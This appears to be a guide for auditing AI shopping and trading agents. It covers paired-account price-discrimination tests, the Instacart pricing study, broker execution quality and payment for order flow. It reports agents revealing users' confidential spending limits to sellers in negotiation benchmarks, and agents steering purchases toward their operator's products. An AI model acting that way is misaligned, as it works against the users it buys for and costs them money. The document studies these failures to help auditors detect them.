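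The tests suit an agent that approves or rejects products one at a time better than one that chooses one product from several. An officer can search every suspicious car, but an agent buying one kettle must reject the rest, however good they are. The agent could apply the same 70% standard to every kettle and then always pick its operator's from those that passed. The user could then get a kettle with a 75% chance when one with a 95% chance was available, even though the standard was the same for both. For an agent that chooses one product, the auditor should also estimate regret from the list of available options.

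Returns are probably the best outcome to measure for most products, because users have to act on their dissatisfaction. They are less useful for cheap products, since few people return a $5 cable even if they dislike it. Returns also depend on how easy returning something is. If the operator offers free returns on its own brand and outside sellers charge $6, users will send back more of the operator's products even if they like both equally. The auditor should compare purchases with the same return terms and allow the same number of days for each.

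Complaints can cover faults that aren't worth a return. But users may complain to the shop, the seller or the agent's operator, and the auditor may see only some of those complaints. Users also rarely complain about a bias they haven't noticed, and most users of the persuasive bookshop chatbot noticed none.

Repeat purchases are good evidence that a user likes a brand of coffee or detergent, but they are of little use for products people rarely replace, such as kettles. They are also misleading if the agent places the second order, since an agent that favoured a brand once will probably favour it again. The auditor should count only repeat orders in which the user asked for the brand by name or bought it without the agent.

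None of these outcomes reliably shows whether a user overpaid. A user may be delighted with a kettle that cost $15 too much. The outcomes can also undervalue cheap products, because a $26 product that people return slightly more often than a $38 one may still be the better buy. The auditor can compare products within a narrow price range or, where a dollar value is available, use it instead of classing users as satisfied or dissatisfied, which the general version of Gaebler and Goel's test allows.

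### Favouritism that may not hurt shoppers

Even a sound finding of favouritism doesn't show how much users lost. Farronato and colleagues used their model of shoppers' choices to estimate what would happen if Amazon moved its own brands down by four places, their full advantage over similar products. Consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, would fall by 0.33%, or about one cent per search. Moving the brands down by two places, to correct only for the part of that advantage that hidden appeal doesn't explain, would also leave shoppers slightly worse off.

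This is because shoppers' preferences differ. On average, participants said they would pay $1.75 less for an Amazon-brand product than for an equivalent $25 product from another brand, but some preferred Amazon's and benefit from finding it near the top. Removing Amazon's brands would cost shoppers 5.5% of their surplus, or 18 cents per search, compared with 3.2% for removing the same number of products at random.

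The estimates cover only the short run. In the calculation for removing Amazon's products, rival brands can change their prices but can't improve their products or leave the market. The researchers set shoppers' average price sensitivity from outside data because their experiment couldn't measure it. All the participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on a computer. One of the researchers, Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the work was complete.

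Other cases may be worse for shoppers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that bias in the Kindle deals reduced shoppers' surplus by 3.3% and revenue by 5.3%, though they present these figures mainly to illustrate their method. Amazon's own books were much further out of place there, by about 24 positions in a list of 50.

The defence that some shoppers like the house brand is also weaker for an agent. Farronato and colleagues found no sign that Amazon tailored its results to shoppers' demographics, so ranking its own batteries highly helped shoppers who wanted them and got in the way of everyone else. An agent chooses for one person at a time and can ask what that person prefers. If it buys the operator's batteries for users who prefer another brand, those users gain nothing from other users' satisfaction.

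## Check whether different users pay different prices

An agent that chooses for one person at a time may also get some people worse deals than others, and an average will hide it. Users can end up with unequal results in several ways:

| Pattern | Example | Could the users' own preferences explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same item, different prices | Two users pay $48 and $52 for one kettle from one shop | No, if delivery and returns are the same |
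| Different items | The agent shows one user a $60 grinder and another a $90 one | Yes, if the second user is an enthusiast |
| Different bargains | The agent talks a seller down to $85 for one user and $97 for another | Partly, if the second user wanted a quick deal |

A membership or a coupon might explain the $4 difference in the kettle's price, but a difference in taste can't, because both users wanted the same thing. For the other two patterns, a difference between users is weak evidence unless the auditor gives the agent the same preferences, budget and deadline for every test user.

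### Pair the accounts

The standard method comes from Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*. Two shoppers can see different prices because an item sold out between their requests, or because the requests reached different data centres. To measure this noise, the researchers ran one of their test accounts twice. An auditor of a shopping agent can do the same:

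1. Choose one trait to test, such as the user's phone.
2. Set up account A, an identical duplicate A′, and account B, which differs from A only in that trait.
3. Send all three the same request, word for word, at the same moment.
4. Record the final prices, including fees and discounts.
5. Repeat with many requests over several days.

The gap between A and A′ is noise, and the gap between A and B is noise plus any effect of the trait:

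effect of trait = average gap (A, B) − average gap (A, A′)

AI agents add noise of their own, since the same model can make different choices when it receives the same request twice.

Suppose that in each round, two accounts either pay the same price or differ by $10. A and B differ in 30 of 100 rounds, an average gap of $3. A and A′ differ in 20 of 100, an average gap of $2. The phone therefore seems to add $1 to the average gap.

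An auditor who treated the $2 as a known constant would calculate a 95% confidence interval of about $0.10 to $1.90 and report discrimination. But the $2 is also an estimate, and another 100 rounds could easily have given $1.50 or $2.50. Allowing for this widens the interval to about −$0.20 to $2.20, so noise could explain the whole $1. With 400 rounds and the same averages, the interval would be about $0.40 to $1.60. (This treats the two gaps as independent. Since both involve account A, it is better to subtract one gap from the other in each round and calculate the interval from the results.)

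The auditor can learn more by checking which account paid more in each round. If B paid more in 25 of the 30 rounds and A in the other five, B paid $2 more on average, with an interval of about $1 to $3. Noise should not consistently raise one account's price, so this is much better evidence than the $1.

### Use many accounts

These intervals assume that the noise in each round is independent of the noise in other rounds, which wasn't true on Expedia. Hannak and colleagues found that their duplicate accounts never saw the same results, while some accounts with different browsers matched perfectly. Expedia was using a cookie (a small file that identifies a browser) to assign each visitor at random to one of three test groups, and visitors typically stayed in the same group from one search to the next. Two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top.

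When the researchers cleared the cookies after every search, 62% of the results matched the largest group, 21% the next and 9% the smallest. At those rates, an auditor with only three accounts would find A and A′ in the same group and B outside it almost one time in five. The auditor would see no noise between A and A′ and wrongly attribute B's different results to the phone. A hundred more rounds with the same accounts would mostly repeat the mistake. So the auditor needs many accounts of each kind, and should treat the number of accounts, not the number of rounds, as the sample size.

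### Compare what users see

When users see different items, the auditor has to compare whole lists. Hannak and colleagues used three measures:

- The Jaccard index is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on either. It is 1 if the lists contain the same products and 0 if they share none.
- Kendall's τ compares the order of two lists. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.
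- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) measures how close a list is to putting the most expensive products first.

To calculate nDCG, the auditor adds up the prices, giving less weight to products lower down:

DCG = p₁ + p₂/log₂(2) + p₃/log₂(3) + …

The auditor then divides the result by the DCG of the most expensive possible order. Suppose one user sees grinders at $90, $60 and $40, and another sees them in reverse order. The lists have a Jaccard index of 1 and a τ of −1. The first has an nDCG of 1 and the second about 0.89. If B's lists consistently score higher than those of A and A′, something is pushing B towards expensive products. Those products might still suit B better, so the accounts must state the same preferences.

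In the spring of 2014, the researchers used these measures on ten US retailers and six travel sites. They first had 300 people search from their own browsers, and alongside each search they sent two identical ones from blank browsers. Four retailers and five travel sites showed signs of treating users differently, although on most sites fewer than 0.5% of products differed in price.

Tests with controlled accounts then identified some of the traits responsible. Cheaptickets and Orbitz charged members about $12 less for about 5% of hotels. Travelocity charged people on Apple mobile devices about $15 less for a similar share of hotels. Home Depot showed more expensive products to people on phones. But none of the controlled accounts reproduced the differences that real users saw at Sears and Newegg, so an audit that finds no differences rules them out only for the traits it tested.

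### The same groceries at five prices

Noise between identical accounts can also cost users money. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative studied the grocery service Instacart with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, and published the results in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, volunteers filled baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time. Of the 437 who took part, 193 submitted usable data.

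About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. One basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. The researchers convert this into $1,200 a year for a household of four, which is the difference between always paying the lowest total and always paying the highest. If Instacart regularly changed which prices each shopper got, most households would pay an amount nearer the middle.

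Shoppers' age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart made no meaningful difference to what they paid. This fits the company's reply that it assigned prices at random and used no personal data in the tests. The result doesn't prove the company's claim, because 193 people spread over five tests are too few to rule out small effects, and the volunteers were not typical of US shoppers.

If Instacart's explanation is right, a paired audit would have found that prices differed as much between duplicate accounts as between any others, and would have estimated an effect of zero for every trait. An auditor who reported only that zero would have missed that some people were paying almost $10 more for the same groceries. The auditor should report the price gap between duplicates as a separate result.

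Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it would no longer support tests of item prices. According to Fortune (2025), the company denied that the tests were "surveillance pricing", which uses personal data such as income or shopping history. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that shops and food brands may still test discounts on the platform. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to set discounts, so an auditor who compared only list prices could miss the discounts, which are the part of pricing most likely to be personalised.

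In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its algorithmic pricing. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Walmart and Uber, to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

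### Agents that reveal what a user will pay

When agents negotiate, users can end up paying different prices even if the seller starts by offering everyone the same deal. Suppose one user would pay up to $200 for a coffee machine and another up to $260. A seller who learns both limits can charge the first user $200 and the second $260.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures how much it costs a user when their agent reveals their limit. The benchmark plays 252 situations, such as refunds and medical bills, against each of seven tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The other side is a fixed program, not an AI model, and once it has the user's limit, it offers exactly that and stays there. Replaying a negotiation with one sentence added therefore shows how much that sentence cost the user.

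The benchmark scores a deal by how much of the available gain the agent won:

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

Here *v* is the value of the deal to the user, *r* is the worst deal they would accept, and *v\** is the best that a faithful agent could have obtained. In one run, the user would accept a credit as low as $145 from an internet provider. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned the $145, and the provider gave $145, so the surplus was zero.

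A careful rule-based agent averaged a surplus of 0.70. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced its surplus to zero. Two small language models lost about 0.3 in negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the added sentence, and in which they hadn't already revealed the limit themselves. They probably lost less because their deals were already worse. Across 17 open-weight models, the share of negotiations in which the agent revealed the limit ranged from 2% to 80%.

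These losses are close to a worst case because the program exploits a limit as fully as it can, whereas today's AI sellers often fail to use a limit they have. But the 80% disclosure rate doesn't depend on how aggressive the seller is, and an agent that reveals limits so often puts its user at risk whenever a seller learns to exploit them.

An agent can also reveal the limit without stating it. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer agent discussed headphones with a seller agent, and a separate model estimated from the conversation the most the buyer would pay. Some buyer agents had a confidential budget between $50 and $500. Others had only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, which the researchers had matched to one of the same amounts.

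Each extra $100 raised the estimate by only about $21 for the agents with a confidential budget, but by about $100 for those with a description. Removing personal details from the conversations afterwards only lowered the second figure to $93. The student's agent still questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and accepted high prices.

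It may therefore be safer to give an agent a secret number than a detailed description, although the description helps it choose well. All the agents in this experiment ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and shopped only for headphones. The experiment measured what a seller could infer, but not what it would charge. The seller had a fixed price list and could offer a discount of up to 10%.

### The seller's discrimination or the agent's leak

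An auditor who finds that some users pay more needs to know whether the seller recognised those users or the agent gave them away. The auditor can change what the seller sees about the user separately from what the agent knows. These invented figures are average prices for the same coffee machine from one seller:

| | Agent told the limit is $200 | Agent told the limit is $260 |
|---|---|---|
| New account at the shop | $180 | $192 |
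| Account with a history of expensive purchases | $184 | $196 |

The purchase history adds $4 to the price regardless of what the agent knows. To confirm that the seller is responsible, the auditor can send identical messages from both kinds of account, so that the agent's wording can't explain the difference.

The higher limit adds $12 to the price whichever account the agent uses. The agent may have revealed the limit, or it may have bargained less hard because it had more to spend. The auditor can test this with a scripted seller that responds to offers by a fixed rule and ignores everything else in the conversation. If the agent with the higher limit still pays $12 more, it is giving in too early. If the gap disappears, the real seller was probably using something the agent wrote. Asking another model to guess the limit from the conversation would help confirm the leak.

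The $12 is a failure of care by the agent's operator, and possibly of loyalty if the operator profits from it. Auditors should keep the product the same throughout, because a user's apparent wealth can also change what an agent recommends, as it did with the sponsored flights.

### When unequal prices are illegal

Charging two people different prices is not generally illegal in the US. Hannak and colleagues explained in 2014 that the federal law against price discrimination covers manufacturers and distributors, not shops selling to consumers. They considered it unclear whether a shop could legally set prices by race, religion or gender.

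Newer rules are about the use of personal data. Some require companies to disclose it and others ban it. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, by Smalley (2026), and a law firm's briefing, *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026), describe most of them. This was the position in mid-November 2026:

| Where | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
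| New York State | Companies must disclose the use of personal data in pricing | In force since November 2025 |
| US (FTC) | Failing to disclose it adequately may break existing consumer law | Policy statement proposed in August 2026 |
| New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland | Bans on surveillance pricing | Enacted |
| Seattle | Ban for grocery chains with at least 20 shops | Enacted; due to start in September 2027 |
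| New York City | Ban covering most industries, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the council, not yet in effect |
| New York State | Ban | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor's signature |

The reason for a price gap therefore matters more than its size. Charging someone $10 more because of their search history could break several of these rules, but charging them $10 more at random probably would not. The Seattle and New York City bans also allow ordinary loyalty schemes and group discounts, so similar rules would probably allow the members' prices at Cheaptickets. An auditor can use paired accounts to get evidence that a personal trait changed the price, but must also rule out a permitted discount to show a violation.

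These rules apply less clearly to a seller that works out the most a user will pay from the agent's behaviour. Alavi and Nozari argue that rules aimed at disclosed data can't cover this, because the user never discloses a figure. A court might still treat the conversation as personal data, depending on how the law defines that term.

New York's required notice reads "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Groundwork Collaborative points out that the law doesn't make the company say which data it used or whether the data raised the price. When an agent does the shopping, the user may not see the notice at all, because a notice on the shop's page might reach only the agent. The auditor should record whether the agent passes it on to the user.

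## Check the prices a trading agent obtains

Share prices are easier to check than shop prices. US exchanges publish the best available prices for each share throughout the trading day, so an auditor can compare what an agent paid with the best price at that moment. Researchers have tested brokers this way for years, and most of their methods also work on trading agents. These methods test only the price, not whether the agent should have bought the share.

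### From the agent to a wholesaler

A commission-free US broker usually sends an agent's order to a wholesaler, a market maker that specialises in orders from ordinary investors, rather than to an exchange. The wholesaler often sells the customer the shares for slightly less than the exchanges' best price. It can afford to because ordinary investors seldom know anything that isn't already reflected in the price, so they are safer to trade with than professionals.

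Most brokers receive payment for order flow from these wholesalers, which could have spent the money on better prices for customers. But a broker doesn't necessarily earn more by choosing one wholesaler over another. Huang, Jorion and colleagues explain in *Who Is Minding the Store?* (2024) that the broker sets the rate, which can be zero, and typically charges every wholesaler the same.

Wholesalers don't tell brokers their prices in advance, so a broker has to choose a wholesaler by its past performance. An auditor likewise has to place an order to find out what price it would get.

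### Measure the price

The auditor needs five quantities:

- The best quoted price is the highest price that anyone on an exchange is bidding for the share (the best bid) or the lowest at which anyone is offering to sell it (the best offer). A buyer compares their price with the best offer, and a seller with the best bid.
- The quoted spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer.
- The midpoint is halfway between them.
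- Price improvement is how much better the customer's price is than the best quoted price.
- The effective spread is twice the gap between the customer's price and the midpoint. Doubling it makes it comparable with the quoted spread, which is the cost of buying at the best offer and selling at the best bid.

Suppose the quotes are $10.25 and $10.30, and the agent buys at $10.28:

midpoint = (10.25 + 10.30) / 2 = $10.275

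price improvement = 10.30 − 10.28 = 2 cents

effective spread = 2 × (10.28 − 10.275) = 1 cent

effective spread / quoted spread = 1 / 5 = 20%

A ratio of 100% means the customer paid the full quoted price, and 0% means they traded at the midpoint. Here, a customer who bought 19 shares paid about 10 cents more than at the midpoint and 38 cents less than at the best offer.

Averaging this ratio across orders can mislead. *What Does Best Execution Look Like?* (Ernst, Malenko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two purchases of 100 shares each. The best offer is 2 cents above the midpoint for the first and 4 cents above for the second. If a wholesaler takes 2 cents off the first price, the ratios are 0% and 100%, an average of 50%. If it takes 2 cents off the second instead, the ratios are 100% and 50%, an average of 75%. Customers pay the same total either way, so a wholesaler judged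 by the average could improve its score by changing which order it discounts, without saving customers any more money. The auditor should instead divide the total effective spread by the total quoted spread, which gives 67% in both cases.

The best quoted price can also be too easy to beat. Levy points out in *Payment for Order Flow and Price Improvement* that this quote left out hidden orders and orders for fewer than 100 shares, known as odd lots. Orders he sent straight to the market got prices that averaged about 0.04% better than the official quote. So if a broker reported a 0.05% improvement, its wholesalers might have contributed only 0.01%.

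### Identical orders at six accounts

To compare brokers fairly, *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2025) used about 85,000 simultaneous market orders, placed from six accounts at five brokers. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the available price. The main sample contained 128 stocks, chosen to cover a range of prices, company sizes, volatility and trading volumes. Most orders were for about $100, or one share if that cost more. The researchers sold each holding about half an hour after buying it, and randomised which broker received its order first.

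They calculated the cost of each round trip by comparing their return with the return from buying and selling at the midpoint. This removes any rise or fall in the share price over the half hour. Schwarz and colleagues reported these averages in slides for a 2024 conference:

| Account | Price improvement, as a share of the quoted spread | Payment to broker, cents per share | Round-trip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
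| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 0.099 | 0.072% |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 0.180 | 0.197% |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | 0 | 0.234% |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 0.215 | 0.314% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | Not available | 0.444% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | 0 | 0.462% |

For someone who buys $200 of shares and later sells them, these costs range from about 14 to 92 cents, before any commission. The sample included many rarely traded stocks with wide spreads, so someone who buys only large companies would probably lose less.

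Payment for order flow doesn't explain the differences. Interactive Brokers Pro received no payments and got the worst prices. Robinhood received 0.116 cents a share more than TD Ameritrade, but its customers got 3.4 cents a share less price improvement. Even if the wholesalers had recovered all of the extra payment by giving Robinhood's customers worse prices, that would account for only about a thirtieth of the gap.

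The choice of wholesaler doesn't explain the gap either, because wholesalers gave TD Ameritrade and Robinhood different prices for the same trade. When the two brokers' orders were simultaneous, TD Ameritrade's price improvement was 22.5 percentage points greater, whether the orders went to the same wholesaler or to different ones.

One possible reason is that wholesalers set prices according to who a broker's customers are. Orders are less profitable to fill when many of the customers are well informed or buy the same stock at the same time. Schwarz and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this. Price improvement differed by more than 30 points between minutes when other investors were mostly buying a stock and minutes when they were mostly selling it, a gap as large as those between brokers.

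Levy reached a different conclusion about payments after trading random stocks at random times. More than 75% of his TD Ameritrade orders got the midpoint or better, compared with 25% at Robinhood and roughly 20% of those he sent directly to the market. The wholesaler Susquehanna paid TD Ameritrade 10 cents per hundred shares and filled its orders at the midpoint, but paid Robinhood 75 cents and gave its orders no price improvement. Levy infers that Robinhood gave up better prices in exchange for higher payments.

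That may be true of Robinhood's agreement with Susquehanna. But Levy compared only two brokers that accept such payments, so any other difference between them could equally explain the gap. His trial was also much smaller, at about 1,000 trades, according to Schwarz and colleagues. Six accounts are also too few to rule out a small effect of payments, but they do show that an auditor can't infer a customer's loss from the size of the payment.

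### Do brokers use the cheaper wholesalers?

Huang and colleagues extended the experiment to about 150,000 trades between December 2021 and May 2023, and compared wholesalers within each broker. The difference in cost between the most and least expensive wholesalers was between 42% and 151% of the broker's average. A wholesaler that was 10 points more expensive than the broker's average in one month tended to be about 7 points more expensive in the next.

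Brokers could therefore have predicted which wholesaler would be cheapest, yet four of the six in the study hardly changed where they sent orders. These four sent more orders to wholesalers that gave worse prices. Fidelity, for example, sent about 40% of the researchers' trades to Citadel, which was on average the most expensive of the four main wholesalers for those trades.

The researchers then simulated a rule that sends each month's orders to the wholesaler that was cheapest the month before. The ratio of effective to quoted spread fell from 0.313 to 0.233 on average, a drop of about 26%. When they calculated the percentage reduction for each broker and then averaged those, the drop was 34%. The savings were 33% to 60% at the four unresponsive brokers and 8% to 14% at the others.

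Ernst and colleagues found much more responsive brokers in internal data from three anonymous firms that together handle more than half of US retail share trading. When a wholesaler's ratio rose by one percentage point, its later share of orders fell by about one point. All three brokers rewarded better performance, though each measured it differently.

Several differences might explain the disagreement:

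- **Size of order.** Most of Huang and colleagues' trades were odd lots. A broker may choose wholesalers by their prices on larger orders, and its routing would then look unresponsive to anyone who saw only small ones.
- **Choice of brokers.** Ernst and colleagues studied firms that volunteered their data, and these may monitor wholesalers more carefully than the rest.
- **Period and measure.** One of the three brokers focused on the last 30 days. Its routing was harder to predict from the last five or 45.
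- **Chance.** Ernst and colleagues drew samples from one day's odd-lot orders for shares in JPMorgan. Even a sample of 1,000 orders put the best two wholesalers in the right order less than 60% of the time.

Chance probably isn't the main reason, because one month's costs predicted the next month's too well for Huang and colleagues' rankings to have been mostly luck. Order size is a better explanation, because results at one of the three brokers changed after it began to focus on odd lots in January 2020. Before then, its routing of odd lots resembled what Huang and colleagues found. Within about a year of the change, the average ratio on odd lots fell from over 80% to below 30%.

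The same change casts doubt on the 34% saving. As odd lots became cheaper at that broker, large orders became more expensive. Huang and colleagues assume in their simulation that wholesalers wouldn't change their prices in response to the new routing, which is reasonable for their own small trades but not for all of a broker's orders. Ernst, Malenko and colleagues (2023) also warned in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that a wholesaler that received every order would have no reason to keep improving its prices.

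An auditor who finds that an agent's orders go to an expensive wholesaler should therefore ask how the broker treats its other orders. If the broker earns the same from every wholesaler, the loss looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty. The audit should also cover whole months, because Ernst and colleagues found that wholesalers lagging behind their rivals gave worse prices early in the month and better ones as the broker's next review approached.

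### Broker reviews and public statistics

Rule 5310 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires them to use reasonable diligence to get a price "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". They don't have to get the best possible price on every order, but they must review the quality of their trades at least quarterly and compare the markets they use with others. If they find material differences, they must change where they send orders or justify not doing so.

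An auditor can ask to see these reviews. A broker that never did them may have broken the rule even if its prices were good. The online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle FINRA's claims that it failed to review its customers' share orders properly, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

Two sets of public statistics also help. The SEC's Rule 606 requires brokers to report where they send orders and what payment they receive for them. Rule 605 requires wholesalers and exchanges to report the prices customers got. Until recently, neither set showed the prices a particular broker's customers got from a particular wholesaler, and the Rule 605 reports left out odd lots.

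Combining all brokers' orders can make the better wholesaler look worse. Suppose wholesaler X's ratio is 10% on orders from a broker with cautious customers and 50% on orders from a broker with well-informed ones. Wholesaler Y's ratios are 15% and 55%, so X is cheaper for both. But if 80% of X's orders come from the second broker and 80% of Y's from the first, X's overall ratio is 42% and Y's is 23%. (This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The figures are invented, but Huang and colleagues found the same problem in real data.)

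The SEC has since extended Rule 605 to brokers with many customers. The new version also requires each firm to publish a free summary of its execution quality, as the SEC's *2025 Order Execution Summary (OES) Data Report* (2025) explains. Firms had to comply by 1 August 2026, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Extension of Compliance Date for Disclosure of Order Execution Information*. The new reports should make brokers much easier to compare. Ernst and colleagues expect the reports to separate each broker's results by wholesaler as well, but Huang and colleagues don't.

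Another part of Rule 606 lets customers ask their broker where it sent each of their orders from the past six months. Volunteers who use a trading agent could request these records and donate them to the auditor.

### Rules that may change

In the US, Rule 611 currently forbids firms to buy above the lowest published offer, or sell below the highest published bid, without first trading at those quotes (Katten, *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule*). On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing the rule. Customers would then depend on competition and on brokers' duty of best execution, according to Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026). Comments closed on 17 August. In October, Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reported that proposed changes to the wider set of market rules could come in early 2027.

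If the SEC abolishes Rule 611, some customers may get prices worse than the best quote. An auditor could still calculate price improvement, but it would sometimes be negative, and a broker would need a good reason for that.

The EU has banned payment for order flow since March 2024. The ban covers orders from retail clients and from clients who opt to be treated as professionals, according to JD Supra's *How does revised MiFIR address PFOF?* (2024). Germany used an exemption for its domestic business until 30 June 2026. Three weeks later, its financial regulator, BaFin, named three ways of getting round the ban that it considers illegal, as PwC Legal's *Germany’s PFOF ban is now fully in force* (2026) reports.

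Even under a ban on payments, a broker can have a conflict of interest if it profits from running the market where its customers trade. *Trade Republic receives license for its own trading venue* (heise online, 2026) reports that a subsidiary of the German broker Trade Republic got permission in January to run such a market, although the company had not said how it would use the license. An auditor should therefore ask what the broker's whole corporate group earns from an order.

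The end of the German exemption is also a natural experiment. An auditor could compare the prices German brokers obtained before and after July 2026 with those in EU countries where the ban already applied. If prices improved more in Germany, the payments had probably been costing customers money, unless the German brokers changed something else at the same time.

### Two cases about customers' losses

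In December 2020, the SEC penalised Robinhood for misleading customers about these payments and for failing its duty of best execution. The SEC found that Robinhood had accepted unusually high payments in return for less price improvement. Robinhood paid $65 million without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC estimated the loss by calculating how much more price improvement certain Robinhood orders would have received at competing brokers, then subtracting the commission of about $5 that those brokers charged at the time. This left a loss of $34.1 million. Because Robinhood customers avoided that commission, a customer whose price was 1 cent a share worse lost money only on orders of more than 500 shares. Most rivals now charge no commission either, so the same price gap today would lose the customer money on an order of any size.

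In *Klein v. TD Ameritrade*, customers accused the broker of failing to provide best execution because it sent orders to the venues that paid it most. Their expert proposed using software to calculate the loss on each trade, and a trial court allowed them to sue as a group. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2021. It held that establishing who had lost money would require evidence about individual trades, even if software did the calculation. The appeals court overturned a second such decision in 2024.

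The SEC could rely on a total loss, but the customers needed a figure for each person. An experiment like Schwarz and colleagues' is well suited to estimating the total because it shows that one broker's prices are worse on average, though some of its customers will still have got the better price. To calculate each customer's loss, the auditor would need to know what another wholesaler would have charged for each past order, and that price was never recorded because nobody asked for it. An auditor who runs parallel orders should report both the average loss and the share of orders that got a worse price.

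### Test the agent as well as the broker

When an agent trades, the broker's routing is only one source of loss. The agent may also act late, trade too often or use the wrong type of order.

To measure delay, the auditor records the midpoint when the user gives the instruction and again when the agent places the order. For a purchase:

cost per share = (midpoint at order − midpoint at instruction) + (price paid − midpoint at order)

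Suppose the midpoint was $10.245 when the user asked for the shares. Eight seconds later it was $10.275, and the agent bought at $10.28. The purchase cost 3.5 cents a share more than the original midpoint, and 3 cents of that came from the delay. An auditor who looked only at the 20% ratio would have missed those 3 cents.

One such delay proves little, because the price could just as easily have fallen. If price changes during the delay have a standard deviation of 5 cents, the auditor needs nearly 400 orders to estimate the average cost of delay to within half a cent. If the other part of the cost has a standard deviation of 1 cent, about 16 orders would be enough. If the average delay cost is well above zero, the agent may be reacting to news after the price has moved, or someone who can see its orders may be trading ahead of them. If the user has to approve each order, the auditor should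 measure the waiting time separately, since the agent can't control how quickly the user responds.

Excessive trading can cost a user much more than a bad price. If an agent bought and sold a $200 holding on each of the 250 trading days in a year, the user would lose about $157 at Robinhood's average cost in the experiment. Trading once a month would cost less than $8. If the shares cost $20 each, Robinhood would receive about $11 in payments from the daily trades, so a user can lose much more than the operator gains.

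The auditor can count trades that cancelled each other out. If an agent bought 16 shares and sold six on the same day, it traded 22 shares to gain ten. Some reversals are sensible, for example after unexpected news. To test whether payment for order flow causes reversals, the auditor can give the same standing instruction to agents running the same model in accounts with and without such payments.

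The type of order affects both the price and the chance of trading. A limit order sets the highest price the buyer will pay, so it may never go through. Suppose an agent places 100 limit orders at $10.27 when it could have bought immediately at $10.28. Seventy go through, but the price rises before the other 30 can, and the agent eventually pays $10.36 for those. The successful orders seem to save 1 cent a share, but the average price across all 100 is about $10.30, nearly 2 cents more than buying immediately. The auditor should therefore trace every instruction to its final outcome, including any order that the agent cancelled.

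The main experiment used only whole shares, but agents also buy fractions. In a smaller comparison by Schwarz and colleagues, average price improvement on fractional-share orders ranged from 4.2% to 43.6% of the quoted spread at the three accounts shown. A broker that gets good prices on whole shares may get poor ones on fractions, so the test orders should match what the agent's users buy.

An auditor can separate the agent's effect on price from the broker's by placing a simple scripted order at the same moment as the agent's, at the same broker and for the same amount. Any consistent difference in price between the two comes from the agent. Scripted orders at several brokers then show how much the price depends on the broker. The auditor should use the kind of accounts that agents use, because wholesalers might one day price agents' orders separately.

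Agents can also get worse prices by acting alike. If thousands of them check the market each morning and buy the same stock in the same minute, wholesalers may offer all of them less price improvement. An auditor could mistake this for disloyalty by the broker. Comparing orders for the same stock in crowded and quieter minutes would help distinguish the two causes.

### Shopping without a best quote

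Shopping is in one respect easier to audit than trading, because a shop shows the full price before the customer pays. An auditor can send the same request to several agents, record the prices at checkout and buy nothing. Schwarz and colleagues had to complete every trade, and lost about $23,000 of their own money, according to the Olin Blog.

Shopping lacks the price benchmark that share trading has. Ford shares of the same class are identical whoever sells them, but two offers for the same kettle can differ in delivery, returns and warranty. No law requires shops to send their prices to a central record or to sell at the lowest price any of them displays. Shops also rarely quote a price at which they would buy the kettle back. Without a bid, the auditor cannot calculate a midpoint or effective spread, and can measure only the gap between the price paid and the best comparable offer.

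Goods with a standard identity are the most like shares. New copies of a book with the same ISBN are interchangeable, as are sealed memory chips with the same part number, so the auditor can treat the lowest reliable delivered price as the best offer. Gold coins are especially similar, because gold has a public market price and many dealers quote prices for both buying and selling.

For other goods, the periodic review may be the more useful part of best execution to copy. An operator could check every quarter whether its agent's usual shops charged more than others for the same products on similar terms, then either change how the agent chooses or explain why not. This wouldn't require knowing the best possible price for each product. An auditor could repeat the comparison on a sample of purchases and check whether the operator acted on the findings of its own review.

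## Check which investments the agent chooses

An agent can get an excellent price for an investment that its user shouldn't own. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, mentions two funds that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Vanguard's charged 0.17% a year and Guggenheim's charged 2.28%, a difference of $211 a year on a $10,000 investment. Tests of execution measure cents per share, so an agent could choose Guggenheim's fund and still pass them all.

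Operators can earn money from an agent's choice of investment in several ways. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, explain that automated advisers often favour funds from their own company, and that income from order routing, securities lending and revenue sharing can also bias what they recommend. An auditor can look for five signs:

| Sign | What to calculate | What the operator may earn |
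|---|---|---|
| Higher fees for the same index | Fund's fee minus the lowest fee available for that index | A payment from the fund |
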